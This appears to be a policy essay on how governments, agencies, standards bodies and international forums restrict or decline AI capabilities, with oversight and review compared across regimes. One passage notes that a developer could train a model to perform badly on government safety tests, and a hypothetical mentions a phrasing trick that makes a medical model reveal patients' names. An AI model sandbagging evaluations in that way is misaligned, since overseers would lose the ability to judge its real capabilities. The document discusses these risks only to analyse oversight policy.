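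The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people briefed by the White House. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, hold it in a secure environment and log who uses it. Several officials would take part in the review, rather than one responsible office. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies outside the process would not see the details.

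The framework leaves out open-weight models. This is strange for a policy about checking models before release, since nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. By then, Trump and six technology companies had signed a separate accord, which was also voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. These measures check how companies control their own models, but don't specify what would lead the government to block a release or what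 a company could do about it.

A review process has replaced the case-by-case decisions, but there is still no public procedure for refusing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from this history that the framework is voluntary in name only. That think tank is a critic of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much friendlier to the right, reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Both seem correct about the practical effect. The Center for American Progress also thinks the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and judicial review.

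### What the EU AI Act allows

The European Union's parliament and member governments adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright, whichever model is involved. The original list included social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The bans took effect in February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force, which gave companies time to change their products or dispute what the bans covered. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

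A ban of this kind leaves the model available for other uses, as OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra do. An employer may not use a chatbot to detect which workers are unhappy, but may still use it to write employment contracts.

The power that most resembles Lutnick's is in Article 93. The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds it over general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's AI Office would normally start by asking the developer for documents. If these don't settle the matter, or if independent scientists warn of a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It may then discuss remedies with the developer and make any of its promises binding. If that isn't enough, the Commission can request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

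The word "request" understates the pressure here, because a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law set no such penalty for OpenAI if it ignored the request about GPT-5.6.

However, the Act lets the Commission demand safety measures only when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, while a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". This is a weakness in the drafting, because it would be odd to require more evidence for fixing a model than for removing it. The EU's general principle of proportionality should prevent that, but nobody can be sure until a court has ruled on it.

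Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU law already gives to makers of ordinary products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. Before acting, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to be heard. If the matter is too urgent for that, it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

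The developer usually has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing doesn't automatically suspend a recall, so a developer that can't wait for a judgment has to ask the court for a temporary suspension. Customers have a harder time challenging the decision because it is addressed to the developer. A customer must usually show that the decision affects it individually, in a way that sets it apart from other customers. A European company in Legion's position would probably fail that test.

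These protections are still untested. The Commission could enforce this part of the Act only from 2 August 2026, and it doesn't appear to have restricted or recalled any model under Article 93 since then. Comparing the EU process with Lutnick's letter therefore means comparing what the EU has promised to do with what the US did under pressure.

### Italy's orders against DeepSeek and ChatGPT

European data protection law offers a better test because regulators have used it. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority gave the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot 20 days to say what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January, the authority called this answer completely insufficient, prohibited the companies, effective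 immediately, from processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation.

The Italian order came nearly as fast as the American one, but the authority announced it publicly, named the law, and said what was wrong with the companies' reply. The companies could contest the order in the Italian courts. The order also aimed at a fairly specific harm, the transfer of personal data to China. DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, and the order did not forbid a hospital in Milan from running one on its own servers, which would send no patient data to China. But it also would not have stopped someone from misusing a downloaded copy, so an order of this kind is of little use against a dangerous capability.

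The authority had done something similar to ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. On 11 April the authority listed the changes the company had to make, including clearer information for users, a way to object to the use of their data, and age checks. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. Publishing the conditions let Italians see what the regulator wanted and judge whether it was worth losing the service for a month. It doesn't guarantee a quicker outcome, since ChatGPT was unavailable for longer than Fable 5.

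### How the regimes compare

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | GPT-5.6 request | EU recall under Article 93 | Italy's DeepSeek order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control law, with doubts about whether it covers online use | No formal order | The AI Act | EU data protection law |
| Notice | Immediate effect; officials say they had asked for changes first | Before the public launch | A hearing, with at least ten working days unless urgent | Two days after the first questions |
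| Reasons | None in the letter beyond the laws it cited | Security concerns, mostly through OpenAI and unnamed officials | Exact grounds, given to the developer | Public |
| Duration | "Until further notice"; 18 days in practice | 12 days of limited access | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Review | US courts, on narrow grounds | Little for a court to review | EU courts | Italian courts |

None of the four has an automatic end date. The European regimes do better mainly on giving reasons and allowing review, which take a regulator little time. Their legal basis is also clearer, because legislators had considered this type of decision in advance. An EU recall would still affect Americans who have no vote in the EU if a developer found it simpler to withdraw a model everywhere, as Anthropic did in June for a similar practical reason.

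### When speed and secrecy are justified

Suppose the national health regulator learns on a Friday that anyone can make the medical model reveal patients' names by phrasing a question in a certain way. Giving the company ten working days to respond would leave blackmailers two weeks to use the trick, and publishing the trick to justify stopping the model would teach it to more of them. Even though it might be wrong, the regulator should stop the model that evening and keep the method secret, because two days without the model would probably do less damage than two days of exposure.

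Officials may also have learned of the danger from a spy or a company that won't speak publicly, and may not yet know how far it extends, so they will sometimes stop a harmless model. A rule that never let them make this mistake would also prevent them from stopping a dangerous model in time. This is the best defence of what Lutnick did on 12 June, and it holds even if Anthropic was careful. New ways around a safeguard can appear after any amount of testing, so the danger could have been real even though, as the think tank CEPA points out, US and UK officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

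But the defence covers only what speed and secrecy protect. It was sensible to keep the method from the public, but the company needed it to repair the model. Attackers would have learned nothing useful if the government had disclosed which official made the decision, why it thought an export law applied, or what kind of improvement would end the ban. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026), a European law professor, could not tell whether the order reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, and the government could have told him more without helping attackers.

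Commey's point about substitutes applies to emergency stops too. If other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, as Anthropic claimed, cutting off one model would mostly have inconvenienced the defenders who used it. The government may have had evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous. But it needed to compare the models at some point, and failing to do so became harder to excuse the longer the ban lasted.

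The emergency argument hardly applies to GPT-5.6. The model was not yet public, so the government could have taken a few days to write down its criteria while OpenAI waited. The argument applies even less to the August framework. Officials may need to keep their cybersecurity tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and attackers could learn what worries the government. Neither reason justifies hiding who reviews a model or how long they have.

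In some emergencies, governments can already act first and justify themselves soon afterwards. Under the EU AI Act, police in an urgent case may start using live facial recognition without approval from a judge or independent authority, but they must request it within 24 hours and stop if they don't get it. In the United States, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, but must then apply within seven days to a special court that sits in private and hears classified evidence. A similar law for AI models would have let Lutnick stop Fable 5 on the Friday evening and required him to show a judge his evidence by the following Friday.

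## Agencies that decline to use AI themselves, including in secret

Government agencies also decide which AI capabilities to use in their own work. A tax office that turns one down is deciding only for itself, but taxpayers can't switch to another tax office. They therefore have some claim to know why theirs chose a slower or less accurate method. If the agency is an intelligence service, the people affected may never learn that it had a choice.

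### High-impact AI in civilian agencies

The main US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum usually known as M-25-21. Under them, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to ML Strategies (2025), the areas covered include privacy, health, and access to housing, credit and employment. A program that decides which veterans get a disability payment would be high-impact, but one that summarises meetings would not.

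An agency must test high-impact AI before deploying it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who use it and let affected people appeal. The agency must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements until it does, and must give the system up if the agency can't reduce the risks enough. The agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* notes that agencies must publish their waivers and justify them.

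The rule sensibly requires an agency to stop using a system that fails its requirements unless someone signs a waiver. But Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the Chief AI Officer is supposed to both enforce the rules and promote the agency's AI strategy. An officer who has spent a year promoting a system is badly placed to decide whether to exempt it from testing.

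Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, based on enquiries to 28 agencies, reports that they handled the deadline differently. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, although its own list included a retired high-impact pilot.

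Other agencies reclassified some of their systems, an easier way to avoid having to shut them down. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That advice is reasonable for a program that checks applications for missing pages, but would be hard to defend for one that ranks 500 applicants when the manager reads only the top 20, because the ranking has effectively rejected the other 480.

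Agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses each year, including those they have retired. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that they listed about 3,600 uses for 2025, of which roughly 9% were retired. Outsiders can therefore count more than 300 decisions to stop a use, though some agencies may simply have replaced an old program with a newer one. The list leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

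### Why public bodies abandon automated systems

In 2022 the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, published a study of 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Doubts about whether the systems worked were a common reason. Lawsuits, protests and press investigations also contributed, and several of these pressures often combined. The sample consists of cancellations that researchers could find, so it probably includes too many public scandals and too few programs that an office quietly stopped using. The study also has no comparison group of systems that survived similar criticism, so it is hard to say how much any one pressure matters.

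An agency may stop using a program without making clear why, as one British case shows. The Home Office used a program that sorted visa applicants into risk groups, partly by nationality. Campaigners sued, arguing that it was discriminatory, and in August 2020 the department stopped using it before the court ruled. The department said it would redesign the process but did not accept the campaigners' claims. Applicants got the result they wanted but never learned whether the department had stopped because the program was unfair or because the department expected to lose the case.

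The Australian government ignored an internal legal objection to its Robodebt scheme and later had to repay hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, which government lawyers had advised in 2014 would not be lawful without new legislation. The lawyers were right, but they could only advise, and the people who received debt notices had no way of knowing about the advice.

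### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters at a briefing covered by Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon. Any refusal therefore comes from a review of the individual weapon.

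Under the 2023 version, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields the weapon, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Each of them can therefore block it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires both rounds of approval again.

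Weapons exempt from this review include supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person to choose each target could be fatal, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, but must now tell Congress.

The directive also doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that aren't weapons. The three officials may therefore never review a program that finds targets and recommends them to a pilot, even if the pilot has only seconds to disagree. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That seems right where the person approving the strike can't realistically check the recommendation. But if the officials had to approve every map and sensor program, they would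 soon be signing approvals they hadn't read.

The officials who can refuse are also under pressure to approve. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued the department's case against Anthropic. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI and ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

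### The list of prohibited uses

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security to accompany its National Security Memorandum 25. The framework prohibited agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

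That list is almost certainly no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but the framework and the 2024 memorandum were so closely linked that the phrase would make little sense if it didn't cover the framework.

The new memorandum's shorter list bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance limit adds little to existing law and doesn't settle whether agencies may use AI to combine personal records they have bought legally. Several of the old prohibitions also only repeated existing law. The nuclear prohibition went further, but Congress had separately stated a policy of requiring human action to carry out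 a president's nuclear decisions, so that limit doesn't depend on either memorandum.

The White House also ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as lip service. Outsiders can't check whether the annex contains strict prohibitions that would answer this criticism. They also can't enforce the published limits, because the memorandum, by its own terms, creates no rights against the government.

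### What secrecy changes

Suppose an intelligence agency discovers that the medical model can identify foreign officials in stolen hospital records, and that it works equally well on the records of the country's own citizens. The director permits the first use and refuses the second. Two years later, a new director permits both. Those citizens can't object to the change because they never knew that the agency had the model or that the previous director had refused to use it on their records.

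Congress cut off funding in 2003 for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching large collections of personal data, after a public outcry. But it allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified part of the budget. In 2006 *National Journal* reported that parts of the programme had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency under new names. Congress may have had good reasons to treat foreign intelligence differently from domestic surveillance, but many citizens thought the government had given up the whole project.

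In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its unclassified targeting doctrine without telling the public, and the latest version available to the public dates from 2018. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The new text and the Pentagon's reply could both be true, since the doctrine describes the future.

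Secrecy also makes a refusal less useful, because a country that secretly decides not to build a weapon gives its rivals no reason to stop building theirs. But if the country announces its decision, an enemy might learn which attacks it no longer needs to prepare for.

### Who can see a secret refusal

Some overseers can examine secret decisions on the public's behalf, though their powers differ considerably.

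| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The agency's records, including classified ones, unless the agency's head uses a national security power to block the inquiry | Documents, but not a change in the decision |
| Congressional committee | What agencies report, and what members know to ask for | Testimony and documents; with the rest of Congress, it can also cut funding or change the law |
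| Court that can hear classified evidence | The evidence in a case before it | A change in what the government does, if the law has been broken |
| Public, after declassification | Records that survive and that the government releases, often after 25 years or more | Nothing directly |

An inspector general is probably best placed to discover that an agency has dropped a restriction, because the office works inside the agency and can read its files. But the office can only recommend a remedy, and its independence is fragile. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

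Committees can do more, but only about what they find. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of them told investigators that their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps staff understand those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The answers came from officials describing projects that were going ahead, so a survey of this kind wouldn't find a weapon that officials had rejected, or one they had later approved under another name.

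Courts have the strongest powers but the fewest opportunities to use them. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that people challenging a surveillance law had no standing to sue because they couldn't show that the government was going to intercept their communications. The patients in the example would face the same obstacle. A court that approves surveillance in advance, like the one that hears foreign intelligence cases, avoids this problem because the government has to come to it. But the government comes only for permission to do something, so an agency has no reason to tell the court about a capability it has declined to use.

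Declassification after 25 years lets historians judge the decision, but it comes too late for most of the people the decision affected. Its main value is that officials may write better reasons if they expect them to be made public eventually.

### Secret patents

The US government has long secretly barred some inventors from publishing their inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who deliberately discloses it can go to prison for up to two years.

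An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed every year without limit. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce. He can also ask the agency for compensation once the patent office decides it would otherwise have granted the patent, and sue if he and the agency can't agree on an amount. But he has to prove what he lost on an invention he wasn't allowed to show to buyers.

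About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, up from about 5,000 in the late 2000s. Many cover work that the government paid for. The growth suggests that annual renewal is a weak safeguard when the agency that wanted the secrecy also decides whether it is still needed.

An inventor who quietly obeyed a secrecy order could only try to persuade the secretary of commerce to lift it. Public protest has sometimes worked better. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

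The Act would rarely stop an AI company, because a developer that keeps its model's parameters as a trade secret doesn't have to describe them in a patent application. But it shows that a government can publish the number of its secret refusals for decades without revealing what they cover.

### Should the existence of a refusal ever be secret?

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting governments classify the content of a decision record but never its existence. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Each omission from the summary would need a stated reason and a time limit.

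This would have helped the patients in the example. The supervisor would know that the first director had refused to use the model on citizens' records and could ask the second why he had changed the policy. One objection is that states won't reveal military secrets. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that governments notify legislatures about certain offensive uses of AI. It answers the objection by saying that a notice need only confirm that a review took place and give its conclusion on proportionality. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already examines classified material in closed sessions.

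But sometimes the existence of a record is secret. In the 1970s the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine, and US courts have since accepted that answer in other cases. If an agency published an entry saying that it had declined to identify people from hospital records, foreign hospitals would know what to protect. Even an entry with no description could reveal something if it appeared a week after the theft of those records.

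The proposal works better if it treats the supervisor and the public differently. An agency should never be able to hide a record's existence from the supervisor. The public could get an annual count of records, as with secret patents, and the individual summaries later. If an agency makes so few decisions that even a count would reveal too much, several agencies could publish a combined count.

An agency could still avoid the rule by never creating a record. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* considers a similar case, in which an executive escapes its duty to notify the legislature by never making the finding that triggers the duty. The paper proposes attaching the duty to the authorisation of a deployment instead. That works for approvals, but an official who refuses authorises nothing, so a record of refusals has to begin earlier, when someone asks for permission or starts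 testing the capability.

The Pentagon already does something like this for defences against drones. Under a memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026, an official who rejects a request to use such a system must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If the official doesn't answer within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the secretary's office. A military can therefore record its refusals even when it is trying to move quickly. But the memo is meant to speed up approvals, and requiring a signed explanation only for refusals gives busy officials a reason to approve. For AI, an official who approves a capability that a predecessor refused should have to sign an explanation too.

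## What standards bodies and international institutions can refuse

Unlike an agency that turns down an AI system for its own staff, standards bodies and international institutions seldom control anyone's use of AI. They can decline to write a standard, withhold a certificate, exclude a member or declare a use unacceptable, but these refusals have little effect until others act on them. If a certification body won't certify the medical model, the company can still offer it, but the missing certificate matters if hospitals or the law require one, or if insurers charge more without it. Similarly, when the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, suspended Russia's membership in 2023, the suspension itself didn't close any Russian banks.

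### The IETF and wiretapping

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is open to anyone, writes many of the technical standards that let computers communicate over the internet. In 1999, one of its working groups was designing a standard for internet telephone equipment, and some participants asked whether it should include wiretapping functions. Makers of ordinary telephone equipment had long built in such functions, often because the law required phone companies to have them.

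The IETF had never done this before, so its leaders opened a mailing list to discuss it. In its opening message, the IETF asked whether some other group would do the work anyway, and whether the IETF would do it more securely. Close to 500 people subscribed and about fifty posted. Twenty-nine people later spoke at a meeting in Washington. Many opposed the idea and very few strongly supported it, but a sizable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands.

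The two committees that lead the IETF decided against including wiretapping functions in its standards. RFC 2804 (IETF, 2000) names the 26 committee members who endorsed the decision and gives their reasons. The committees thought an international body was the wrong place to design for wiretapping laws, which differ between countries. Adding the functions would also make the standards more complex, and complexity almost always creates security flaws. Someone would then have to protect the wiretap itself from intruders. Police could already intercept much unencrypted traffic with existing tools, and the IETF saw no engineering solution that would let them read traffic that users had properly encrypted.

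The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its participants disagreed and equipment can't detect whether a particular wiretap is moral. This made its reasons easier for outsiders to assess. A police officer and a privacy campaigner can both examine the claim that a built-in wiretap makes a network easier to break into. Later events supported that claim. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the interception software in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. But the IETF's reasons were not entirely neutral, since someone who cares more about catching criminals could accept all the technical points and still think the loss of security worthwhile.

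The IETF's refusal didn't stop wiretapping. *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004) described how equipment from Cisco, a large maker of network hardware, could support it. Baker had chaired the IETF when it refused. His two roles may have been consistent, because RFC 2804 had encouraged companies to publish their wiretapping methods so that others could find the weaknesses. The IETF published Cisco's document with a note that it was not a candidate for a standard. Another standards body, ETSI, wrote its own interception standards, and in 2005 US regulators extended wiretapping duties to broadband and many internet phone services.

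The IETF's refusal therefore limited mostly its own actions, as the hospital's did when it declined the medical model. A standards body could also decline to write a common format for police forces to exchange face recognition matches. Each force could still buy face recognition, but sharing the results would be harder.

### European standards for AI

Companies have a stronger legal reason to follow European AI standards. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards.

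The European Commission described how this works in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Experts on their joint committee, JTC 21, draft them, and Commission officials attend as observers. The Commission then checks the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. A company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

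Suppose a standard required a medical model to match the right patient in 999 out of 1,000 test cases. A company whose model passed could show the authorities its results. A company that used a different test would have to convince them that its test was good enough. It could still succeed, because following the standards is voluntary. A member of JTC 21 makes this point in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, advising companies to prepare for the law without waiting for the standards.

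Several bodies can withhold the presumption of conformity. JTC 21 can fail to agree on a text, and the Commission can decline to publish a reference to it. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. These refusals can make a system harder to sell, but they do not forbid its sale. If there is no harmonised standard to follow, for example, a company that makes a face recognition system must normally get a certificate from an independent assessor. The assessor can refuse the certificate, but the Act requires that the company be able to appeal.

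CEN and CENELEC can't block the law by refusing to write standards. If they turn down the Commission's request, miss the deadline or produce inadequate standards, the Commission can write "common specifications" that give companies the same presumption of conformity.

The standards are late. When the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it hadn't published a reference to any of the AI standards because CEN and CENELEC were still developing them. It had already proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that the Commission said the standards and guidelines should be ready first. EU legislators agreed to the delay. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such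 as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

It is reasonable not to make a small company guess what the law requires. But the delay may have lasting effects, because the Act mostly doesn't apply to systems already on the market when the rules start. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warns in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system sold before December 2027 may stay outside it indefinitely unless someone substantially alters it. The IETF kept a capability out of the common design by declining to write a standard, whereas CEN and CENELEC's lateness delayed safeguards while companies could keep deploying.

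### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

States have tried to jointly refuse a capability in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and already restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member objects. They still agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely.

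On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible set of rules but did not settle whether the rules would be binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The five that voted against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

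The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and kept negotiating until the next morning. More than 100 states wanted a binding treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks to resist stricter limits and that the United States didn't support binding rules either. The members settled for two more years of work. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

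Defenders of consensus usually argue that a ban achieves little unless the countries that have the weapons join it. If Russia stays out, a state that gives up autonomous weapons may one day face Russian ones without any of its own. Campaigners reply in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that some states have used the consensus rule to obstruct progress.

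The campaigners seem to have the better argument about negotiations, though not necessarily about the treaty that would result. A new protocol to the convention would bind only the states that accepted it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate and then declined to join. Instead, its objection limited what they could do in that forum. Russia may fear that a ban would embarrass it or deter customers for its weapons, but this hardly entitles it to stop a hundred other states from making promises to each other.

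Those states could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, though the United States limited its own use of such mines for years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several countries bordering Russia, including Finland and Poland, decided to leave the treaty. A treaty can change how people regard a weapon even if the strongest military powers don't join, but governments may leave it when they feel threatened.

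### The pause before Asilomar

Biologists once agreed on a temporary refusal much faster. In July 1974 Paul Berg, an American biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria given new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from animal viruses might escape and spread disease. Berg had no power to stop anyone, but laboratories seem to have complied.

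In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to end the pause. They recommended precautions that increased with the estimated danger of an experiment, including secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The next year the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

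The pause lasted only about seven months and covered particular experiments, so researchers gave up little by waiting. Few laboratories could do the work, many relied on the same funder, and there was hardly any commercial market yet. A state that gives up an autonomous weapon has no comparable assurance that its rivals will do the same, and it can't expect the restriction to end within months.

The scientists at Asilomar also had a problem with standing. They were entitled to pause their own work, but ending the pause exposed other people to whatever risk remained. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered its own pause on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of them experts in the field, to study them. The panel members were able to assess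 the scientists' reasons once somebody explained them, and they allowed the work to go ahead with some extra precautions.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI risks but not to refuse any particular system. Their officials first discussed AI as part of trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

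Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. Shared tests could eventually give both countries the same evidence for refusing a dangerous model.

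Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

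Even Bessent's version would allow a general to launch a thousand drones that choose their own targets, because the general was involved in starting the operation. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is easier to apply because it specifies the weapon and the decision.

### Buchanan and Keohane's test

Buchanan and Keohane's standard for the legitimacy of global institutions requires the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also be minimally morally acceptable, meaning it doesn't persist in serious violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not. It needs integrity, meaning its conduct doesn't regularly depart from its own procedures and goals. It must also be transparent enough for outsiders to contest its actions and its goals.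 Acceptability, benefit and integrity are matters of degree, so an institution can be weak on one and still have a fair claim to legitimacy.

| | IETF on wiretapping | EU standards for AI | Autonomous-weapons talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Not sought, though nobody has to use its standards | Given through EU law | Given by joining the convention |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Met | Met | Met |
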